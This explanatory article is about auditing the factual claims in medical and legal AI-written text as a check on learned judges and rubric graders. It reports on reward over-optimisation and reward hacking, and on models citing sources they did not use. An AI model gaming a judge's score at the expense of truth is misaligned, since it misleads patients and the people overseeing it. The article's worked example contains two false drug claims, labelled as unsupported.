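# Claim-level factuality audits of medical and legal text as a check on learned judges

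## Long answers, learned judges and training for a higher score

A claim-level factuality audit measures how much of a long text is true. An auditor (a person or a computer program) splits the text into individual statements and checks each one against evidence such as medical literature, a patient's record, a statute or a court judgment. Interest in the method comes largely from the growing use of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft medical and legal documents. Developers often use other language models to grade the drafts, then train the writing model to earn better grades. Audits can help test whether better grades mean truer documents, which is still an open question.

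### Text without an answer key

Much medical and legal writing is long free prose. A doctor answers a patient's message by explaining a symptom, advising on a medicine and saying when to seek help. A hospital issues a discharge summary when a patient goes home, and the next doctor relies on it for the diagnoses, the course of treatment and the follow-up plan. A lawyer writes a memo that applies the law to a client's facts and reaches a conclusion.

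Unlike multiple-choice exams, medical and legal documents have no answer key, because many different texts can do the same job. Clinicians compile a discharge summary from a record that is about 80 percent free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, and two careful clinicians can select and phrase the material quite differently. At a Dutch academic hospital, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. Both groups of summaries had a median total of 14 points out of 15. The model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and these differences cancelled out in the total. Both raters trusted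 the physician's version in 95.5 percent of cases and the model's version in 85.3 percent, a gap that the total score does not show.

Law adds a difficulty because two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions and both have a respectable argument. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) notes that German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model solution. Graders also disagree with each other. In one German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script using the model solution, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

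Even without an answer key, some claims in a long medical or legal text are either right or wrong, such as the dose of a drug or the holding that a memo attributes to a judgment. An audit checks these claims and leaves judging the document's overall quality to others.

### Judges that are themselves models

Software that compares an answer's wording with a reference text is poor at scoring open-ended prose. Nagl reports that experts' scores for legal summaries correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap (a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement). Developers have therefore turned to learned judges, trained models that score text.

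One common type is the reward model. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then adjusts the reward model until its scores predict their choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the usual formula. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a reader prefers A is

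P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 percent. The formula has no term for truth, so if readers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher.

Studies of replies to patients suggest how far preference and fitness for use can differ. In a study of 195 questions from a public forum, health professionals preferred a chatbot's reply to a physician's in 78.6 percent of evaluations. The chatbot's replies were much longer, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cautions that such figures measure ratings, not clinical effectiveness. When hospitals tried out drafted replies, clinicians nearly always had to edit them before sending,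 according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. These edits did not necessarily correct errors, since a clinician may shorten a draft or add something that only the patient's own doctor would know.

Developers can also instruct a general language model to act as judge, without using preference data. One early instruction, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to compare two answers and lists accuracy as one of six things to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model not to let length influence the result, although Nagl lists a bias towards long answers among the known faults of such judges.

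A reward model and a prompted model used in this way are both holistic judges, meaning they give one overall score or preference for a whole answer. Long answers are hard for them. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty such judges, mostly by whether they could pick the best of four long answers, and the most accurate scored 74.9 percent. But in four of the five groups of tasks, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had selected the "best" answer, so the test largely measures how well judges agree with those two models.

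### Rubric graders and the rubric reward

A rubric grader is a learned judge that marks an answer against a written list of criteria, usually made for that one question. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is a simple sum of those decisions.

The two datasets of such lists that matter most in medicine are HealthBench and RubricHub. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench, from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation (*RubricRAG*, 2026). RubricHub is larger and meant for training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*RubricHub*, 2026) gathered about 110,000 questions with rubrics from five domains. Medicine makes up 27.1 percent of the dataset, and law is not included. Language models wrote the criteria,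 with an average of more than thirty for each medical question.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest legal counterpart to HealthBench, a Chinese dataset of 649 questions from legal consultations and examinations, with 12,337 criteria written by legal experts. The experts also wrote a reference answer to each question, but only to guide the drafting of the criteria, and graders don't have to match answers to it. About a third of the criteria concern legal accuracy. The others cover reasoning, completeness, clarity, compliance with the task and safety, so an answer can gain points in many ways without getting any more of the law right.

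The reward that a rubric yields is the weighted share of criteria met. Li and colleagues compute it as

R = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and b is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. A rubric for a reply to a patient might have three criteria: the reply says when to seek urgent care (weight 5), asks about other medicines (weight 3) and explains the likely cause in plain words (weight 2). A reply that meets the first two gets a reward of 8/10, or 0.8. If the reply also describes a drug interaction that does not exist, the reward stays at 0.8 because no criterion mentions interactions. If it adds a plain but wrong explanation of the cause, a grader that checks only whether an explanation is present will raise the reward to 1.

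Many rubrics try to guard against this by giving faults negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault the answer avoids and divide the total by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. Chen and colleagues deduct points for each fault committed and divide by the highest possible positive total. If the rubric above also had a fault worth 2 points, committing it would lower the 0.8 reply's reward from 0.83 to 0.67 under Mahmoud and colleagues' method, and from 0.80 to 0.60 under Chen and colleagues' method. Both methods penalize only faults that somebody foresaw and wrote into the rubric.

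The main difference between a rubric and an audit is that a rubric checks for what a good answer should contain, while an audit checks what the answer does contain. A false statement outside the rubric's list therefore doesn't lower the score. An audit can catch such a statement, for example an invented drug interaction, but it can't detect an omission, such as a reply that doesn't mention urgent care.

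Evidence on how well rubric graders apply their criteria is mixed. Nagl reports that on a set of 34 criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. In a Polish study covered by the same survey, a model grader with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three texts are a very small sample, but they show that a grader using a list of criteria can give so much credit for small merits that a text with a fatal mistake still scores highly.

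### Training for a higher score

Developers use these scores to train models as well as to rank finished ones. Reward optimisation means training a model to raise the score that a judge or other measure gives its answers. In outline, the model produces several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and developers adjust the model's parameters slightly to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. This repeats with new prompts, often many thousands of times.

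A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. As Lambert explains, it subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the best receives about +1.4, the worst about −1.4 and the middle two zero. In the standard form, every word of an answer receives the same value. A false sentence in the best answer is therefore reinforced as much as the true sentences around it, unless the judge detected the error and lowered the whole answer's score.

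A simpler method is to keep only the best-scoring answer to each prompt and train the model to imitate it. Li and colleagues used this method first and then reinforcement learning. Their 14-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench rose from 22.8 to 69.3, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from more accurate medical facts.

### Why a score can part from what it stands for

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. A learned judge's score reflects the quality of an answer plus some error. Picking the top scorer from many answers therefore selects partly for quality and partly for errors in the answer's favour. If the errors follow a pattern, such as extra credit for a confident tone, training can also teach the model to exploit it in every answer.

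Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, charted the effect early on: as they optimised against one reward model, the score from a larger one, which stood in for human readers, first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since asked how far such training can usefully go. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

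√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and K measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. Once K passes log M, more training brings no further gain and risks a loss. More data raises the limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and lifts the ceiling by only about 40 percent. In these experiments too, a large reward model played the part of the human reader, so the results describe one learned judge as seen by another, and nobody checked whether the answers had become less true.

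Testing on fresh questions does not remove the problem. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model has become better at earning the judge's score, even on new prompts, but the score itself is faulty. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the damage but does not correct the judge.

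Rubric-based grading can fail in two ways, which Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate. The grader may credit criteria that stronger judges consider unmet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important. A better grader helps only with the first problem.

### The question for an audit

A learned judge's score can rise after training because the text has become more accurate, or only because it fits the judge's biases better. The score can't show which happened, because the judge's reliability is in doubt. A second judge may help, but it may share the first one's biases. A held-out audit, whose result developers never use to train or select the model, is a different kind of test. It checks whether the evidence entails each statement, meaning that the statement must be true whenever the evidence is true.

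Suppose a developer audits a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. If both the judge's score and factual precision (the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports) rise, training has probably made the answers more accurate, provided they have not just shrunk to a few safe remarks. If the score rises but precision stays flat, the answers may have improved in other ways, such as clarity or completeness, but not in accuracy.

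The worrying case is when the judge's score rises while precision falls. The judge may have missed the new errors, or it may have detected them and still given more weight to a fuller answer, in which case the fault is in the criteria the developer set. Scores from judges that were not used in training can help narrow this down. If those scores fall along with precision, other judges could detect the loss, and the developer could have found it by using one of them. If every judge's score rises while precision falls, the judges probably share a blind spot, and the audit has found a problem that adding more judges of the same kind would have missed.

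That last pattern would be the best argument for auditing, but it also most needs checking, because audits also contain errors. If a claim checker (the person or model that compares each statement with the evidence) makes mistakes more often on the longer, denser answers that training can produce, precision will appear to fall even when the text is as accurate as before.

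## Splitting an answer into claims and scoring it

The number of errors an audit makes depends on how it divides the text and handles the pieces. The basic piece is the atomic claim, a statement that makes one assertion and can be understood and checked on its own. "Warfarin is an anticoagulant that lowers the risk of stroke" contains two atomic claims, because one could be true and the other false.

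Whole sentences are too large a unit to score. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that the average sentence in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40 percent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. An auditor who marks whole sentences can count every mixed sentence as wrong, but then a sentence with one wrong date scores the same as one that is entirely made up. The auditor can instead use a label such as "partly supported", but people often disagree about when it applies.

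### FActScore, step by step

Most later audits follow the pattern of FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced. They tested it on biographies, which consist mostly of plain facts, and used the English Wikipedia as the evidence source. The automated version has five steps:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences.
2. A language model receives each sentence along with some worked examples and breaks it into atomic claims. This step is called decomposition.
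3. For each claim, a search program retrieves the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
4. A second language model, the claim checker, reads the passages and the claim and answers the question "True or False?"
5. The program works out the share of supported claims in each answer and averages these shares over all answers.

If an answer y contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its score is

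f(y) = S / T

A model's FActScore is the mean of f(y) over the prompts it answered. Each answer has equal weight, whatever its length. If a model gives two answers, one with 5 claims, all supported, and one with 45 claims, 36 of them supported, its FActScore is 90 percent, although only 82 percent of all its claims are supported.

If a model declines to write a biography, the prompt drops out of the average. This can raise a cautious model's score, since precision is much lower for obscure people and a model can avoid those errors by refusing. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the least-known. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, instead give an answer without claims a precision of zero. A model that refuses half of all prompts and averages 90 percent on the rest would score 90 under the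 first rule and 45 under the second.

Very short answers can also score well, because it is easy to be right about one or two things. The published formula does nothing about this, but the program code that Min (2023) released includes a length penalty. If an answer has n claims and n is 10 or less, the code multiplies its score by

e^(1 − 10/n)

An answer with ten claims isn't penalized, but one with five claims scores only 37 percent even if all five are supported. Users can change the ten-claim threshold or turn the penalty off, so two published FActScores may use different formulas.

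In the original study, human annotators checked the claims in biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The study also found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, which is a reason not to judge a long answer by its opening lines.

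Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography. The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, although no single version was best for all three models. An overall score can also be close to the truth because errors on individual claims cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which made the overall score too high. The smaller model, combined with a second test, made more mistakes, but these included both accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones.

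Changing the models used in an audit can shift the scores a great deal. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the method with freely available models and rescored the same biographies. GPT-4 scored 50.1 percent, compared with 73.1 and 59.9 percent in the two original versions. The new version still ranked the ten models it tested in the same order as the original version that gave GPT-4 73.1 percent. Audits before and after training must therefore use the same set-up, or a change of claim checker could be mistaken for a change in accuracy.

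FActScore also assumes that it is clear whether the evidence supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the evidence source does not contradict itself. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia. They often fail for medical text, because a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date and clinical studies can disagree.

Some later methods try to handle conflicting evidence. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability that a claim is true from all the retrieved passages together. In one example, a passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, and the claim now counts as supported.

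### Web evidence and verifiable claims

FActScore's claim checker is given the right Wikipedia page, so it can check a claim such as "His notable film credits include The Game." That sentence is nearly useless as a web search because it doesn't identify the person. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google searches to check claims on many subjects, so it first has a language model replace pronouns and vague references in each claim with names. This step, called decontextualisation, lets the claim keep its meaning when read without the surrounding text.

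SAFE then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, which can remove material that an audit should examine. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the relevance check removed 11 percent of 211 claims. More than half of the removed claims were relevant.

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own method, differs mainly in that it extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with whatever details of time and place it needs. FActScore and SAFE turn nearly everything into claims, including opinions and figures of speech that no evidence could settle. VeriScore's extracting model works on one sentence at a time but also takes the question, up to three sentences before and one after as context, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate revision step.

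VeriScore's extractor is also supposed to skip advice and instructions, which are common in clinical answers. It should extract the verifiable claim "The usual maximum dose is 4 g a day" but skip the instruction "Take up to 4 g a day." To check such sentences, an auditor first has to restate them as claims.

For each claim, VeriScore retrieves up to ten search results, each with a title, a link and a short extract. It labels the claim supported if the results support every part of it and contradict none. All other claims count as unsupported, whether the results contradict them or are inconclusive. When people labelled 320 claims in this way, they found 55 percent supported, less than 3 percent contradicted and about 42 percent inconclusive. An unsupported claim is therefore not necessarily false, so an auditor counting false claims has to separate the contradicted claims from the inconclusive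 ones.

### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

The share S/T is factual precision. To give credit for detail as well, SAFE and VeriScore add a second measure, recall at K:

R = min(1, S/K)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks. An answer with 13 supported claims has a recall of 0.5 if K is 26, and any answer with 26 or more has a recall of 1. F1@K combines precision P and recall R in their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

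F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If no claim is supported, F1@K is zero.

Recall at K only compares the number of supported claims in an answer with a target, K. This is much cruder than ordinary recall, which measures how much of the content that should be in an answer is actually there. Song and colleagues set K for each type of text at the median number of claims per answer across all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of everyday chatbot conversations. K therefore depends on which models are compared, and adding several long-winded ones can raise it and lower the other models' scores.

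Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, criticise this choice of K and point out that the measure ignores padding, since an answer loses nothing by adding trivial true claims after it reaches K. Their method extracts claims from long stretches of text instead of single sentences, which avoids many repeated and otherwise invalid claims. The extracting model also labels each claim from memory, and FaStfact accepts the label if the model's confidence is high enough. For the remaining claims, it downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words compared with 24 for search snippets, and passes the most relevant parts to the claim checker.

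FaStfact also replaces K with K′, the number of claims that human annotators find in that particular answer. Its version of recall is

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

where γ sets how steeply the score falls as S moves away from K′. Wan and colleagues intended this to penalise answers that say too much as well as those that say too little. But if the extraction is perfect, K′ is the same as T, and the gap between S and K′ is just the number of unsupported claims. The formula then penalises those claims a second time and reveals nothing about what the answer left out.

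On 400 answers that people had annotated claim by claim, FaStfact's average score was 0.780, close to the 0.792 calculated from the human labels. VeriScore's average was 0.899 and SAFE's was 0.960. FaStfact also processed only about a quarter as much text per answer as VeriScore and a ninth as much as SAFE. But its average was close to the human one partly because its errors cancelled out. It scored biographies too high (0.677 against 0.522 from the human labels) and a set of open-ended questions and essays too low (0.774 against 0.889).

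Other recent methods are also meant to reduce the work. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. In *EAVer* (2026), a single model groups claims by the person or thing they concern and searches only if its confidence is low for at least one claim in the group. Like FaStfact, EAVer accepts some claims from the model's memory without comparing them with evidence. This saves money but makes the audit a weaker check on models that may have learned the same errors.

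### A clinical answer, claim by claim

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The chatbot replies:

> Warfarin is an anticoagulant that lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. Its effect wears off within 12 hours of the last dose. Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug, and taking it with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller. The usual maximum for adults is 4 g in 24 hours, and regular use has no effect on your INR. I'd try paracetamol first, and I hope your back feels better soon.

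The INR is a blood test result that shows how slowly the blood clots, and doctors use it to adjust the dose of warfarin. With a standard reference on medicines as the evidence source, a careful audit would produce this list:

| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Warfarin is an anticoagulant. | Supported |
| Warfarin lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. | Supported |
| The effect of warfarin wears off within 12 hours of the last dose. | Unsupported: it takes days |
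| Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug. | Supported |
| Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. | Supported |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller than ibuprofen for people who take warfarin. | Supported |
| The usual maximum dose of paracetamol for adults is 4 g in 24 hours. | Supported |
| Regular use of paracetamol has no effect on the INR of people who take warfarin. | Unsupported: it can raise the INR |

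Several claims needed decontextualisation. "Its effect" became "the effect of warfarin", and "the safer painkiller" needed the comparison and the type of patient added. The last sentence of the reply yields no claims because it contains only advice and a good wish.

Six of the eight claims are supported, so precision is 6/8, or 75 percent. The evidence contradicts the other two, so the false-claim count is 2. If K is 10, recall is 0.6 and F1@K is 0.67. The penalty in Min's code would reduce the precision score from 75 to 58 percent because the answer has fewer than ten claims.

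None of these scores reflects how serious the errors are. If the reply had got the INR right but called ibuprofen an antibiotic, every score would be the same, even though the INR mistake is more likely to harm a patient who takes paracetamol every day.

### Shares and counts

Precision and the false-claim count can rank two answers differently when the answers differ in length. An answer with 20 claims, 3 of them false, has a precision of 85 percent, while an answer with 50 claims, 7 of them false, has a precision of 86 percent. The longer answer is slightly more precise but contains more than twice as many false claims. F1@K also ranks it higher, at 0.92 compared with 0.74 for the shorter answer when K is 26.

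The same thing happened with real models. In the results Min released with the code, GPT-4 had slightly higher precision than ChatGPT, 73.1 percent against 71.6 percent. But its biographies averaged about 61 claims and ChatGPT's about 37, so GPT-4 made roughly 16 unsupported claims per biography and ChatGPT made between 10 and 11.

Whether the error rate or the count of false claims matters more depends on how the text is used. The error rate measures how far a reader can trust any one statement. The count better reflects how much work a doctor must do to find and correct every error in a draft, or how many chances a patient has to act on something false. But an empty answer contains no false claims, so an audit of a trained model should report both figures, along with the total number of claims and the share of prompts the model refused. If training has made the answers longer, precision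 could improve slightly while each reader receives several more false statements.

### Why omissions don't affect precision

Both S and T come from the answer itself, so a fact that the answer leaves out affects neither number, however important it is. The reply about ibuprofen doesn't mention that black stools or unusual bruising can be signs of bleeding and need prompt medical attention, but its precision is still 75 percent.

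Removing the claim that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, which answers the patient's question, would lower precision from 75 to 71 percent, and so would removing the claim that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug. A reply consisting only of "Warfarin is an anticoagulant" would have a precision of 100 percent. Min and colleagues give a similar example, a biography of Mary I of England whose statements are nearly all accurate. It describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

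Recall at K doesn't solve the problem. If the chatbot replaced its warning about bleeding with the fact that ibuprofen went on sale in Britain in 1969, the number of supported claims would stay the same, and so would precision, recall and F1@K. When Amatya and colleagues filtered irrelevant claims like this out of long answers by several models, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points.

To find omissions, an auditor has to compare the answer with a separate list, such as a rubric or a set of claims taken from the patient's record.

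## What makes a claim check independent of the judge

An audit can expose a judge's mistakes only if it doesn't repeat them. It may repeat them because most claim checkers and most judges are language models, and a developer could even use the same model for both. An audit can gain independence by using a different model, drawing on outside evidence or addressing a different question, and it can do any one of these without the others.

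### Model, evidence and question

The table shows four ways to check an answer that a rubric grader has already scored.

| Check | Different model | Outside evidence | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model marks the answer against the same rubric | Yes | No | No |
| The same model marks it again, this time with the patient's record to hand | No | Yes | No |
| The same model decides from memory whether each claim is true | No | No | Yes |
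| Another model compares each claim with the patient's record | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mark answers with the same rubric and instructions as the grader used in training, so only the model changed. Such a panel can catch criteria that the training grader wrongly credited, but not errors the rubric doesn't cover. In one medical experiment, they then removed the rubric and asked the same three models which of two answers was better. The models mostly reversed their verdict, so in this case the question mattered more than the choice of model.

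A judge scoring a whole answer can let thorough coverage and a kind tone offset a false sentence, whereas a claim checker only decides whether the evidence supports one claim. If the checker never sees the rest of the answer, the answer's length and style can't affect its verdict. This separation helps even when the same model does both jobs, but it doesn't correct errors the model has learned. A model that has wrongly learned that paracetamol never affects the INR will accept that claim both as a judge and as a claim checker working from memory.

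Models that check claims from memory do better than chance but worse than models that check them against evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models that saw only the claim did better than chance, and giving them the right evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o classified 53.2 percent of claims correctly from memory, while a system that used a much smaller model and live web search reached 76.4 percent.

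A claim checker might not use the evidence it receives. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by removing the evidence. A model read a claim and a document, gave its verdict and named the sentences it relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds of deletion. Once nothing left in the document bears on the claim, the model should reply that it doesn't have enough information.

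On SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, GPT-4o-mini kept 37 percent of its original accuracy after the first deletion, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, kept 52 percent. Some of this remaining accuracy was legitimate, since another sentence in the abstract may support the same claim. After the fourth deletion, they kept 1 and 7 percent. On general claims checked against Wikipedia, which the models probably knew better, they still kept 22 and 32 percent after four deletions.

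The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama model in the usual way, on claims paired with the evidence that settles them. This version gave the right verdict on 90 percent of the SciFact claims, but kept 85 percent of that accuracy after four deletions. A claim checker can therefore score well on a standard test while barely depending on its evidence. Training on additional examples with the evidence removed fixed the problem almost completely and left accuracy at 89 percent. An auditor can run the same deletion test on any claim checker before relying on it.

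### Errors that models share

Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will both accept a false claim. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, the share that both accept is

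p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other 5 percent. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and only 5 in every 1,000 false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, the number rises to 21. The most it could be is 50, if the first model accepted every false claim that the second did.

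Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families. When two models both accepted simple claims, such as that one number is larger than another, typically less than 3 percent of those claims were false. Across three harder datasets, the typical figure ranged from 8 to 37 percent.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly reduced the share of false claims that both accepted. The measurements used simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, while the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families. Much of the overlap came from the models' individual error rates, so an auditor may gain more from an accurate claim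 checker than from one from a different family.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task very close to claim checking: deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is

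k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 percent of the time. Some of the items also divided people, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

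*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar evidence from law. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more alike in their errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong. Human errors seem to overlap less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude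 and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting differs from checking claims, but the gap is a reason to have people check at least a sample of an audit's labels.

These experiments mostly gave every model the same question and the same information. A proper audit changes both, so its errors should overlap less with a judge's than these figures suggest, provided the claim checker really uses the evidence.

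### Supported, true and correctly cited

A claim is supported if the evidence source entails it, and true if it matches the facts. It is correctly cited if the particular document it cites entails it. These properties usually go together, but each can hold without the others. Suppose that an auditor checks a discharge summary against the hospital's record, and the summary makes three claims:

- **The patient is allergic to penicillin**, citing an X-ray report. The record lists the allergy, but only because a doctor once mistook a viral rash for a drug reaction, and the X-ray report doesn't mention allergies. The claim is supported, but it is neither true nor correctly cited.
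- **The patient smokes**, citing the same X-ray report. She does smoke, but nobody has written it down. The claim is true, but it is neither supported nor correctly cited.
- **The patient takes 10 mg of bisoprolol a day**, citing a letter from her family doctor. The letter does give that dose, but it is a typing error for 1 mg. The hospital's record doesn't include the letter and lists the right dose. The claim is correctly cited, but it is neither supported nor true.

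This kind of audit directly tests only whether claims are supported. A separate citation check would pass the bisoprolol claim, and neither check would reveal that the allergy is a mistake.

A citation can also be accurate even when the claim came from somewhere else. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for such cases in models that were given retrieved passages to answer questions. They replaced a fact in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original date had answered from memory. Across six models, this happened with 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims they could test. Among the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims made from memory still carried a citation. A reader will naturally assume that the claim came from the cited passage, but the model may have written the claim first and found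 a citation afterwards.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect the claims made from memory with an entailment model, a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It did no better than chance. They attribute this to models answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with what they have written. But the researchers had removed the original date from the passages, so an accurate checker should have detected the conflict. For one answering model, none of the passages cited for claims from memory contained the date claimed, yet the entailment model rated those claims as better supported, on average, than claims that came from the passages. Small entailment models can evidently miss a wrong date, which is a serious weakness if an auditor uses one to check claims.

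### Contradicted or not found

VeriScore gives unsupported claims a single label, whether the evidence contradicts them or doesn't settle them ("not found"). An answer with 14 supported and 6 contradicted claims therefore has the same 70 percent precision as one with 14 supported claims and 6 not found. The results don't show that the first answer needs correcting, while the second needs a better source or a person to look further.

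The number of claims not found depends heavily on the evidence source. Marinescu and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3 check answers to history questions, with about 22 claims per answer. Using Wikipedia, it labelled an average of 9 claims supported, 1 contradicted and 12 undecided. Using Google Search on the same claims, it labelled 15 supported, 2 contradicted and 5 undecided, and precision rose from 43 to 69 percent.

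Separate labels are useful only if the claim checker applies them reliably. Marinescu and colleagues also had several models use VeriScore's instructions to check the same biographies against the same Wikipedia passages. A small model from IBM found an average of 8 contradicted and 6 undecided claims per biography, while a larger Llama model found 0 contradicted and 18 undecided. An auditor who counts only contradicted claims as false would report a serious problem in the biographies when using the first model as the checker, and none when using the second.

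A claim marked "not found" can still be harmful. If a chatbot invents a clinical trial, no source is likely to contradict it, because nobody publishes a denial of a trial that never took place. A missing claim is more suspicious when the source is more complete. A judgment missing from a database of all of a court's judgments probably doesn't exist, but a web search that finds nothing about a rare side effect is much weaker evidence against the claim.

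### When the judge's score rises and precision falls

Suppose that after training the judge's score has risen and precision has fallen. The tempting conclusion is that the gain in score is not a gain in accuracy. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The audit and the judge do not share errors.
2. Training has not pushed the text into the audit's blind spots.
3. The evidence covers the claims.
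4. Less support means less truth.

Shared errors are a minor threat to this argument. If the audit and the judge both accept the same false claims, training that adds such claims will raise both scores, so shared errors can't easily explain why the scores moved apart. If precision fell despite these errors, the real loss is probably larger than the measured one. Shared errors are a much greater threat when both scores rise, because the audit and the judge may be accepting the same false claims.

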